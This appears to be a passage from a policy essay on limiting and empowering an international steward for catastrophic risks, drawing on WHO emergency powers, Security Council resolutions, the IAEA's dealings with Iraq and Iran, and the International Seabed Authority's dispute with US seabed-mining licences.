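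Suspension needs similar limits, because a government could otherwise get what it wanted just by accusing a steward the week before a decision. If the accusation is serious enough for the steward to step aside, a deputy chosen in advance should take over the pending cases, and existing orders should stay in force.

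## Could the steward itself become a danger?

A tribunal can restrain a steward only while the steward obeys its rulings. Some critics of global institutions fear a body that becomes too powerful to obey anyone. Others expect such a body to make ordinary mistakes that affect the whole world at once. The opposing argument is that humanity might survive some inventions only with far-reaching surveillance and global enforcement. No international body has had that much power, but several have taken exceptional powers in emergencies, and some of those powers outlasted the emergencies.

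### One mistake for the whole world

In *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2018), Craig Lerner, a law professor at George Mason University, argues that little more than a similarity of words supports the claim that global threats need global institutions. He doubts that countries would agree to such institutions, and argues that the institutions would work badly if countries did agree.

People in one institution tend to converge on one opinion because their superiors reward agreement. A dissenter who proves right years later may no longer be there to benefit. Lerner's examples are intelligence failures, such as Israel not foreseeing the 1973 attack while enemy tanks were gathering at its borders. A single body in charge of every catastrophic risk could concentrate on the wrong one, and the people who noticed the mistake might never be listened to.

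He prefers separate bodies because countries that try different rules produce evidence about which ones work, and rivalry can spur them on, as it did in the race to the moon. He also calculates that if ten teams work separately on a problem and each has a 10 per cent chance of solving it, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. He thinks the same people working as one group would probably do worse.

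This is a good argument about inventing vaccines, where one success is enough, but the same arithmetic supports having a single steward when one failure could cause a disaster. If ten national regulators each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly licensing a dangerous experiment, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will do so. With a single steward that has the same error rate, the chance is only 10 per cent.

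An experiment could instead need permission from both a national regulator and the steward. If their errors were independent, both would approve the dangerous experiment only 1 per cent of the time. But if each also wrongly refused one safe experiment in ten, together they would stop 19 per cent of safe ones. And their errors might not be independent. Lerner points out that the space shuttle Challenger had several seals on its booster rockets, but the same cold weather could disable all of them. A steward that relied on the same few virologists as the national regulators would add little protection.

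Lerner's objection about accountability is harder to answer. A global institution's officials can claim to speak for humanity without asking it, because no world electorate can remove them. Lerner fears that a noble mission would make them overconfident and willing to "run roughshod over dissenters". This fear applies to a steward with a narrow mission as much as to a world government, and perhaps more, because someone who believes she is preventing human extinction can justify almost anything to herself.

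Lerner also says that a global body would be too large and unaccountable to act decisively, which seems to conflict with his fear of tyranny. The two objections are consistent if he means that such a body would be useless if it were weak and dangerous if it were strong. A steward would then need enough power to close a laboratory quickly, but not enough to do much else.

### A despotism with no rivals

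The economist Bryan Caplan, also at George Mason University, has described the worst outcome. He starts his argument, outlined on the blog Econlib (2005), by noting that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao.

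Caplan asks whether totalitarian rule has been short-lived by nature or by luck. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each leader passes power to someone equally committed. If the regime has freer rivals, it must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, but what those leaders learn abroad weakens their commitment. A world government would have no rivals, so it would avoid this problem. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger, and any technology that helps with succession the main technological danger.

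Bryan Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand at 5 per cent. The estimate comes from a chapter he quoted on Econlib (2008), and he admitted that it involved guesswork. It covers every route to such a government, so it does not measure how much a steward would add to the danger. He warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the reason for uniting the world, and that unification could prove the greater threat, though he also wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over this.

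Ilya Somin argues in the Cato Institute's *cosmopolitan case against world government* that people who suffer under a national government can sometimes leave, but nobody could emigrate from a world government.

### The argument for more control

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and he thinks humanity has avoided the black ones through luck rather than good policy.

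Humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Scientists would have kept rediscovering the method, and no government could have confiscated all the glass. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city regardless of the punishment, the world today would have about 8,000 such people.

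Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless at least one of three present conditions changes. States cannot reliably stop individuals from committing grave crimes, no global authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have very varied motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade.

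He finds the milder remedies inadequate as general solutions. Censorship only delays rediscovery, punishment does not deter everyone, and it would be very hard to change the motives of nearly all the people who want to cause destruction. The remaining options are policing that can stop almost anyone before they act, and a global institution that can compel reluctant states, because a single unmonitored country could endanger the rest. To show how far this might go, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which software would monitor continuously. He estimates that at about 140 dollars per person per year, the tags would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's output. Such a system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery could spread in hours, so governments might have to build it beforehand and keep it on standby.

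Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, or that this surveillance would be worth having given all its dangers. He admits that it could protect despots from rebellion, and he calls the standby version "turnkey totalitarianism". He also shares Caplan's fear that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative.

The surveillance would also fall mainly on innocent people. If the software detected all 8,000 would-be attackers and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about eight million innocent people, a thousand for every attacker. Officers could clear most of them by watching the recordings, but they would need to decide quickly and have a strong incentive to detain anyone they were unsure about.

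### How much a narrow mission helps

A steward that only licensed and inspected dangerous research would not meet Caplan's conditions for despotism. It would have no army and collect no taxes, and the rival states he relies on would still exist. Its purpose would be to stop scientists from escaping its rules by moving abroad, but dissidents could still flee their own governments.

A narrow mission limits a steward's aims but not its methods. In Bostrom's extreme case, a body whose only task was to prevent mass murder would need to watch everyone all the time, so the steward's treaty would have to restrict its methods too. Brownsword's mission is also less narrow than it sounds, because the commons it protects includes trust and self-esteem. A steward with authority over those could find a reason to regulate newspapers and schools.

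A steward could also strengthen despotic governments without becoming despotic itself. If it required every government to monitor its biologists, some would also use the surveillance equipment against journalists. Caplan's argument is somewhat reassuring, because the governments would still compete with one another, but people living under the worst of them would be less able to resist.

Bostrom's near-term suggestions are much milder than the wearable surveillance tags he describes. He would start with the fields where a black ball seems most likely, for example by having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that fewer people had their own synthesisers. A steward could supervise those companies without watching the general public. This would not stop a danger that anyone could create from household materials, but nobody has yet shown that such a danger exists, and a surveillance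 system kept on standby for it would be open to abuse as soon as it was built.

### How emergency powers become permanent

An international organisation uses emergency powers when it cites exceptional necessity to justify expanding its authority and discretion and interfering with the rights of those it regulates. *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (Kreuder-Sonnen, 2019) examines six cases at the UN Security Council, the European Union and the World Health Organization. Kreuder-Sonnen found that the powers sometimes became permanent, which he calls a ratchet, and that member states sometimes withdrew or restricted them, which he calls a rollback.

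His explanation, summarised on the University of Jena's *Research Projects* page, is that exceptional powers tend to become normal. States roll them back only if critics succeed in portraying them as disproportionate. An excessive power may therefore survive because nobody argued effectively against it.

A steward's performance would be especially hard to judge, because nobody can see the pandemics it prevents. If it closed twenty laboratories and no pandemic followed, critics could call the closures unnecessary. But a pandemic might frighten governments into giving the steward more power, even though it had just failed to prevent one.

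### The World Health Organization in three outbreaks

In early 2003, a new and often fatal lung disease, SARS, spread from southern China to other countries. WHO's rules at the time required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Under its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, WHO still used information that governments had not supplied, criticised China for its lack of openness, and advised people to postpone unnecessary travel to several places, including Hong Kong and Toronto. Canada protested, and WHO withdrew its advice about Toronto after a week. By July the outbreak was under control, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths.

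E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers* recounts how member states then made many of these improvised powers permanent, which Kreuder-Sonnen calls a ratchet. In 2005 they revised the International Health Regulations, which gave the powers a legal basis but also limited them. The director-general could now use unofficial reports, declare a public health emergency of international concern over a government's objection, and issue temporary recommendations. But the director-general first had to consult an emergency committee of experts, and the recommendations were not binding and lapsed after three months unless renewed.

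The first test was the swine flu of 2009. WHO declared an emergency in April and a pandemic in June. Several European governments had contracts to buy vaccine if WHO declared a pandemic, so the declaration was worth a great deal to manufacturers. WHO kept the names of its emergency committee members secret, saying this protected them from outside pressure. The pandemic was milder than many people had feared, and journalists found that drug companies had paid some of WHO's other influenza advisers. WHO published the committee's names only in August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over.

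In 2011, an outside review led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing or of commercial influence on WHO's decisions. But it criticised WHO for keeping the names of committee members secret and for having no consistent measure of a pandemic's severity. The backlash led to several restrictions on WHO's authority, according to E-International Relations. WHO began to publish the names, and in 2013 it advised countries to base their response on their own assessment of the risk instead of WHO's global scale.

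The committee was more cautious in January 2020. It met on 22 and 23 January to consider the new coronavirus in China and could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited until 30 January, after a second meeting, to declare one. An independent panel later concluded that he could have done so by 22 January. If cases double every four days, a delay of eight days quadruples them. But the panel also found that many governments did little even after the declaration, so an earlier one might not have changed much.

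The emergency then lasted until May 2023, and the committee met about every three months to advise on whether it should continue. WHO did not become oppressive in that time. It could not impose lockdowns, and governments ignored its advice against travel bans. National governments used the coercive powers, often with much less outside review than WHO had.

In June 2024, WHO's members agreed to amend the regulations. The amendments took effect in September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, including the United States. They create a higher level of alarm called a pandemic emergency. It applies to a contagious disease that has spread widely or is likely to, threatens to overwhelm health systems, causes or threatens serious social and economic disruption, and needs a stronger international response. The director-general must send governments the committee's composition and views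 with the decision, so he could not repeat the secrecy of 2009.

The amendments leave the final decision with the director-general. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus had declared an emergency over mpox although most of his committee opposed it. WHO's recommendations also remain advisory, because negotiators dropped a proposal that countries commit to following them. Their advisory status is the main reason WHO's emergency powers have been fairly harmless. A steward that could close laboratories would need stricter limits than WHO has.

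### The Security Council as legislator

In September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on the United States, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which required every UN member to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them refuge. Treaties normally bind only the states that accept them, but many of the resolution's provisions came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified. *Christian Kreuder-Sonnen. 2019. Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (Vabulas 2020), a review of Kreuder-Sonnen's book, explains that the Council had effectively made itself a global legislator and ruled by decree.

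The resolution had no end date and no definition of terrorism. Some governments passed vague laws in response and used them against political opponents. Kadi could sue because a sanctions listing named him, but the resolution is a general law that names nobody. States also cannot easily repeal it, because any of the five permanent members can veto a repeal.

The Council used the same power again in 2004. Resolution 1540 requires all states to prevent terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This filled a gap in the older treaties, which dealt mainly with governments. Negotiating a new treaty might have taken a decade. The Council also consulted more widely this time and let states outside it speak in an open debate. Its legislation was useful against catastrophic risk, but fifteen governments had given themselves a power to make law for all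 the others, and the emergency that first justified it had no defined end.

### Limits for a fast crisis

Governments tend to create emergency powers after a disaster, when they have little patience for safeguards. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology governance, and several thought such governance improved only after something had gone wrong. A steward's founders would therefore need to set limits on its emergency powers before a disaster.

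Suppose a laboratory reports on a Friday evening that an altered flu virus has escaped. About 100 people are infected, and the number doubles every two days. The steward wants to close the laboratory, stop three others from working on the same strain, and search the records of the company that supplied the DNA.

The steward's emergency powers should apply only when a trigger in the treaty is met. The trigger should describe effects rather than list diseases, because a list would have been useless in 2003, when SARS was new. Swine flu showed that the trigger should cover severity as well as spread. But on Friday nobody knows how many of the 100 people will die, and waiting two weeks to find out would let infections reach about 12,800. The treaty could accept evidence of spread and a plausible danger for the first few days, then require evidence of severity before any extension. Under this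 rule, the steward would sometimes close laboratories over a mild virus.

A separate panel should then confirm that the trigger has been met. WHO's director-general chooses his committee and can overrule it, and a committee like that could not restrain a determined steward. The panel's decision should be binding, but waiting two days for it would double the infections to 200, and waiting eight days, the gap in January 2020, would raise them to 1,600. The steward should therefore be able to act at once, with the order lapsing after 48 hours unless the panel confirms it. This would limit a wrongful closure to two days. A necessary order would also lapse if the panel gave in to pressure from a powerful government or could not meet, so the panel would need deputies on call.

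Automatic expiry puts the burden on those who want to keep a power. If Resolution 1373 had expired after two years, a permanent member could have vetoed its renewal, rather than its repeal as now. But renewal can become routine, and WHO's three-month limit did not stop the COVID-19 emergency from lasting more than three years. A better rule might limit the steward to its ordinary powers after six months, when it would have time for notice and full hearings. If the virus were still spreading, the change could disrupt the response, and an opponent could delay an urgent closure by demanding every procedure.

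The steward should publish its reasons afterwards, perhaps within 30 days, and show any dangerous details to an outside reviewer. The names of the panel's members should be public from the start. WHO reasonably feared that people would pressure its committee, but keeping the members' names secret damaged trust even though the review found no wrongdoing. The treaty could reduce the pressure by requiring that five members be drawn at random from a published list of a hundred, so that nobody would know in advance whom to lobby. However, a random panel might not include an expert on the virus and would then need time to consult one.

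The most important limit on a steward that could grow into something worse is a ban on widening its own mandate. The treaty could forbid the steward to issue orders outside its mandate but let it warn the public about any danger. That would leave room for a response like WHO's successful one to SARS in 2003, which consisted mostly of warnings and advice, unlike the legal duties the Security Council imposed in 2001. Suppose the steward could close laboratories but had no power over the DNA company. It could publicly ask the company's government to search the records, and member states could vote to give it the power later. If the government refused, the steward might lose the evidence it needed to find other copies of the virus.

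Finally, the people who monitor laboratories should not also enforce the rules. The steward's inspectors would report a breach, and national police would close the laboratory under a court's supervision, so the steward would have no force of its own to misuse. But the police could take hours to act, and a government that wanted to protect its laboratory could tell them to wait. National enforcers can also abuse an international rule, as happened with Resolution 1373, so the steward should order specific acts against named laboratories and never issue a general instruction to suppress a threat.

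Surveillance data needs the same separation. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to give permission before anyone can use a monitoring system. Suppose three officials hold the keys to the DNA company's records, and the steward has a 95 per cent chance of reaching each of them within an hour. If it needs all three, it has about an 86 per cent chance of reaching them in time. If any two are enough, the chance rises to more than 99 per cent, but someone who wanted to misuse the records would have to corrupt only two officials.

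## What happens when powerful states refuse to cooperate?

A steward needs limits on its power only if governments obey it, and Brownsword doubts that the strongest ones would. He distinguishes between the many states that are good citizens and respect international law, superpowers that largely dictate or veto international initiatives and follow their own rules, and rogue states that follow no rules. He thinks stewards drawn only from the good citizens would care about the common interest, but other states could block their measures and the stewards could not make anyone comply.

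The steward's single mission is meant to keep trade from taking priority, but the author admits that capture or corruption could still defeat that mission unless the international culture supports the stewards. An agency might slowly increase the number of good citizens, but for it to have any chance of success, he writes, "all nation states need to be on board".

That is a very demanding condition. The history of nuclear energy and seabed mining suggests that he is right about superpowers, but that an agency can do useful work without everyone's support. It also suggests that a single mission has drawbacks he does not mention.

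### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government was considering how to put the technology under international control. A group of advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection alone would fail. A country with its own enrichment plants could switch them to producing material for bombs, and inspectors would have to guess what its engineers intended. The advisers therefore wanted an international authority to control the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce such material. National governments could operate safer facilities under licence. An inspector who found a secret enrichment plant would not have to prove its purpose, because its existence would break the rules.

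The authority would also do research and develop nuclear power. The advisers feared that a body with only police duties would not attract good scientists and would fall behind the technology it policed. Brownsword's steward could have the same problem, because it would need virologists who understood the newest experiments, and few of the best would want to spend their careers reviewing licence applications.

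Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised plan on 14 June 1946. He added swift and certain punishment for countries that broke the rules, and insisted that no Security Council veto should protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

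Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. He also refused to give up the veto. In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in August 1949.

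The veto was the most visible disagreement but probably not the main cause of failure. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The Soviet government would have had to open its territory and hand over its uranium to a body in which America's friends had most of the votes, while the United States still had its bombs. Stalin also already had his own bomb project and little reason to stop it.

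Dean Acheson, the American official who had overseen the advisers' work, thought that the language about punishment added nothing to the treaty and would almost certainly drive the Russians away. He had a good point. Suppose the Soviet Union had signed and then built a secret plant. Without a veto, the Security Council could have lawfully voted to punish the Soviets, but other countries would still have had to fight a great power to close the plant, and abolishing the veto would not have made them more willing to do so.

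### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Governments settled for a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in Vienna in 1957 and has since become a common model for proposed AI agencies. Its statute tasks it with promoting peaceful nuclear energy and checking that nobody uses its help for military purposes. Since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has also obliged members without nuclear weapons to let the agency check all their nuclear material, a system called safeguards. The treaty recognises the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as nuclear powers. These states were willing to join the agency, but they open only the facilities they choose, so it mostly inspects other countries.

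A Board of Governors with 35 member countries oversees the agency. The outgoing board chooses 13 of them, mainly those most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the rest. No country has a veto, and most decisions need only a simple majority.

The statute forbids the director-general and staff to take instructions from governments, as the chemical weapons treaty did for Bustani, but it also puts the director-general under the board's control. Broadly, inspectors report their findings, and diplomats have a lot of discretion over how to respond. According to Taebi and Kuipers (2019), in *Multilateral Governance of Nuclear Risks*, a country that breaks its safeguards agreement can lose the agency's assistance, its equipment and its membership rights, and the matter can go to the United Nations. But nobody has clearly defined what counts as a breach, and every past case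 has raised its own difficulties. Taebi and Kuipers still consider safeguards the most effective part of international nuclear governance. Protection against theft and terrorism remains almost entirely a matter for national law.

Brownsword would expect the agency's promotional work to weaken its inspections, and it may, since a director-general who has to keep governments happy with their technical assistance might hesitate to accuse one of them. But the promotional work also helped make the inspections possible. Many countries accepted safeguards as part of a bargain that offered them reactors, training and medical isotopes. A body that offered only inspections would probably have attracted fewer members.

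The limits of the inspections became obvious in Iraq. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency regularly checked its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the power to go anywhere in the country, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for bombs. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that the regular inspectors did not visit. Those inspectors had only been checking declared material against Iraq's declarations, so they had little chance of finding anything else. The agency had the right to request a special inspection, but had never used it to look for a hidden site.

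In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. A country that accepts it must report on its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges, even where there is no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples from surfaces and soil, where traces can reveal undeclared enrichment. More than 140 countries have brought a protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have long declined it.

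### Iran after June 2025

On 12 June 2025, 19 of the 35 members of the International Atomic Energy Agency's board voted to find Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

The Iranian news site Tabnak has published what it presents as the latest report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). According to this text, Iran's president signed a law in July 2025 suspending cooperation with the agency, although its director-general, Rafael Grossi, insisted that no country may suspend its safeguards agreement. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for new inspections. Iran cancelled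 that agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board adopted another resolution demanding information.

A second war began in February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear sites. In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but could not enter any other facility. In mid-November an Iranian deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. Grossi said a few days later that the agency could not confirm that Iran's nuclear activities were peaceful (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*).

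The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the 2025 attacks began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. It can no longer verify where this material is. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the attacks began, and they still do not know exactly where the plant is. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that this gap in control does not prove that Iran has diverted anything.

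The ban on instructions protects the inspectors' judgement, but it cannot guarantee them access to a site. The case also does not fit neatly into Brownsword's three kinds of state, because Iran defied the agency while two other members bombed sites that the agency was responsible for inspecting. Grossi told the board that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter and the agency's own statute. Iranian officials accused the agency of giving the attackers a pretext. Whether or not that is fair, a government that expects air strikes has a reason to hide where its laboratories are, and an international steward would face the same problem.

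### The International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority (ISA) has more authority on paper. It administers the mineral resources of the deep seabed beyond national waters, which the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the common heritage of humankind. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) describes the ISA's mandate to "organize, regulate, and control" all mining there for humanity's benefit. Under the convention, nobody may mine there without the ISA's permission.

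The United States refused to sign the convention in 1982 because President Reagan objected to rules that limited production, required companies to share technology, and created an international mining enterprise to compete with them. Largely to persuade the United States to join, other governments agreed in 1994 to drop the production limits and the compulsory sharing of technology. They also reserved a seat on the ISA's council for the country with the largest economy, which meant the United States. President Clinton signed the new agreement, but the Senate never approved it. The United States still hasn't joined, and the ISA operates under the weaker rules.

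The ISA's 36-member council decides on mining contracts after a commission of experts advises it. If the commission recommends a mining plan, the council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its groups of states. If the council does not decide within the time limit, normally 60 days, the plan goes ahead. A steward for catastrophic risks would need the opposite default, so that no activity was licensed if its members deadlocked.

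Critics have long accused the International Seabed Authority (ISA) of being too close to mining companies. Michael Lodge, its secretary-general until 2024, appeared in a promotional video for DeepGreen, the Canadian firm that became The Metals Company. In 2022 the New York Times reported that the ISA had given the company data on valuable areas reserved for developing countries. The ISA denied wrongdoing. In 2023 the German government complained that Lodge was resisting efforts to slow the approval of mining. Lodge denied this. The following year the ISA's members replaced him with Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer who had campaigned for more transparency.

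The dispute continued after his departure. In July 2026 the ISA's assembly gave mining companies provisional observer status and again postponed an overdue review of whether the ISA was doing its job, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026). The environmental group WWF called the decision on observers the wrong signal. But environmental groups are already observers, so the companies can reasonably ask for the same treatment. The postponed review is more worrying, because the members may be putting off criticism of themselves.

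Still, commercial interests have not won outright. The ISA has never authorised commercial mining, and RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) reports that talks on the rules will continue into 2027. More than 45 countries want a moratorium or some other pause. Brownsword's prediction fits the council's voting rule better than it fits the outcome so far.

### Mining licences from Washington

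In April 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up licences for mining in international waters under a 1980 law, which Congress had passed as a stopgap while governments negotiated the convention. The Metals Company had hoped to get the ISA's first commercial mining licence, but it applied to Washington instead, through an American subsidiary.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers US seabed mining law, maintains that such mining is a freedom of the high seas. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), the European Commission and some Chinese authorities dispute this. In *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, Alberts and Alegría examined the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a part of the Pacific rich in metal-bearing rocks, and found that companies had sought or obtained US rights to an area about half the size of the one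 already designated internationally. The ISA had taken 25 years to issue its licences, while most of the US applications arrived within 18 months.

In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together. The Metals Company applied the next day and raised its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Parts of that area overlap with seabed that the company's subsidiaries from Nauru and Tonga hold under contracts with the ISA.

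By mid-November 2026 NOAA had not issued the company a permit to mine. It had certified an earlier application for exploration, which meant it accepted the company's plans and abilities as sufficient. Conservation groups sued on 30 September, arguing that NOAA had failed to let the public see the relevant documents (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). NOAA expected to decide by mid-December whether to certify the larger application. An environmental review would still have to follow certification (PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026)).

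Erik Noble, a senior NOAA official, promised at an industry conference that the agency would issue a first commercial permit within 12 months. Van Dyke reports in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* that Noble also emphasised that the agency's mandate includes helping commerce. A company that leaves the ISA for NOAA therefore still has a regulator with mixed aims, but the countries that want a moratorium have no vote there.

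The ISA cannot give orders to the United States, but it has contracts with the company's other subsidiaries. In 2025 its council asked the expert commission to investigate whether contractors were breaching their obligations by taking part in mining outside the ISA. Greenpeace argues that the Nauruan subsidiary's sponsorship agreement with Nauru, revised in May 2025, shows that the subsidiary was preparing for such mining. If so, a small state that belongs to the ISA was helping a company bypass it.

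Both subsidiaries took the ISA to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in the chamber's first contentious cases about seabed mining. On 18 July 2026 the judges unanimously ordered the ISA to follow due process and tell the companies enough about the investigation for them to respond. They did not stop the investigation, as *Before Exploitation Begins* (Hong, 2026) emphasises. Two days later the ISA's council extended the Nauruan subsidiary's exploration contract, on the grounds that the company had met all the criteria for renewal (Mongabay, *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract*, 2026).

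This was a success for the Rule of Law, because a company that felt mistreated by an international regulator could go to court, an option the Haitian cholera victims lacked, and the judges protected its rights without ending the inquiry. It was much weaker as a response to a superpower, since The Metals Company kept its exclusive international rights to explore part of the seabed while asking the US government for permission to mine some of the same area.

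### Strong powers or wide membership

The international atomic authority that Baruch proposed would have been powerful, but it was never created. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) attracted nearly every country by relying on consent and largely exempting the nuclear powers. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) has binding authority over its members, but the country most eager to mine the seabed is not one of them. Anyone founding a steward would have to decide how much of its power to give up to attract more members.

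Suppose a strict steward removes 80 per cent of the catastrophic risk from research in the countries that join it. A lenient steward removes only 30 per cent, but every country joins. If the strict steward's members are responsible for 40 per cent of the world's risk, it removes 32 per cent of the total, slightly more than the lenient one.

But some scientists will move their work to countries that are not members. If a quarter of the risk that the strict steward removes reappears in those countries, the strict steward reduces risk by only 24 per cent, and the lenient steward does better. The strict steward is then the better choice only if its members account for more than half of the risk, compared with more than 37.5 per cent if no work moves.

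The Metals Company's turn to Washington suggests a real danger that regulated activity will move to states that refuse to cooperate. The danger could be greater for research than for mining, because a scientist can take a virus abroad more easily than a company can find another deposit like the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. The countries with the most advanced laboratories matter most to the risk calculation and are often the hardest to pressure, so a strict steward that recruited a hundred small states could still cover very little of the risk.

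The calculation may still make the lenient steward look better than it is. A government can join a weak regime for respectability and continue prohibited work in secret, as Iraq did, while other countries relax because inspectors have found nothing. A strict steward might also win over sceptical governments by showing that its rules are workable.

### Starting with monitoring

Governments could avoid the choice by starting with a body that only monitors, as Pamlin and Armstrong suggested for their Global Risk Organisation, and adding powers once they trust it. The IAEA's history gives this approach some support. Its inspectors' rights grew considerably, although that took forty years, from 1957 to 1997, and the discovery of a secret bomb programme.

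Those rights can also shrink. Iran began applying the Additional Protocol in 2016 and stopped in 2021. Monitoring is a bigger demand than it sounds, because inspectors need to enter laboratories that governments may consider vital to their security. An agency that can't get in can still report publicly that it doesn't know what is happening. This warning is useful, but other countries then have to decide how to respond without good evidence.

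### Clubs and conditional benefits

Willing countries can also act together without waiting for the rest. In the 1970s, after India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, a few exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed to restrict what they sold. Since 1992 its members have generally refused to sell reactors and fuel to countries without nuclear weapons unless those countries accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The group has leverage because its members make things that other countries want. But such a group depends on its strongest members to apply its rules to their friends, and in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for India at America's urging.

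Countries that make DNA synthesisers could form a similar club and refuse to supply laboratories that kept the steward's inspectors out. Brownsword thought that stewards drawn from his good citizens would have no way to secure compliance, and the club would give them one. This would work only until an excluded country learned to build the machines itself.

The ISA's members already have some leverage of this kind. The convention bars them from recognising title to minerals taken outside its rules, so a company with only an American permit might have trouble selling its metal abroad. Greenpeace reports that Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch firm, has agreed to provide the technology for The Metals Company's American venture. Switzerland and the Netherlands both belong to the ISA and could pass laws against such work. Legal 500 lists action under other countries' laws among the risks for companies that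 mine with American permission.

The ISA could also write contracts that lapse if an affiliated company seeks a licence elsewhere. Such a term would have been much easier to enforce than the subsidiaries' current contracts, which oblige them to follow the convention but leave the ISA to determine whether a sister company's application in Washington breaches that duty. The ISA would need to publish the term in advance, because inventing it during a dispute would violate the due process that the judges had just ordered it to respect. Even then, a company might decide that American permission was worth more than an ISA contract.

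Offers of benefits also work only if other states trust the governments making them to keep their promises. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew and restored its sanctions in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. The next offer was harder to believe because a new president had abandoned his predecessor's promise, which is the weakness Majone saw in commitments by elected governments.

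The best precedent for conditional benefits is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Only 24 countries and the European Community signed it at first. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, so the more countries joined, the more the others lost by refusing. Later, its members created a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it. Universal support therefore resulted from the treaty's success, whereas Brownsword treats it as a precondition.

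A steward with Brownsword's single mission would have few benefits of its own to offer. It could still decide which laboratories met its standards, and governments could reward those laboratories with research grants, export licences or a share of new vaccines. That would keep commercial aims out of the steward's mandate while keeping the incentives that helped the IAEA recruit members. But a steward that restrained a technology with great commercial or military value could not expect the help that the Montreal Protocol received. The United States supported the protocol from the beginning, and American chemical companies were already developing substitutes.

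## How independent and accountable would the proposed AI agencies be?

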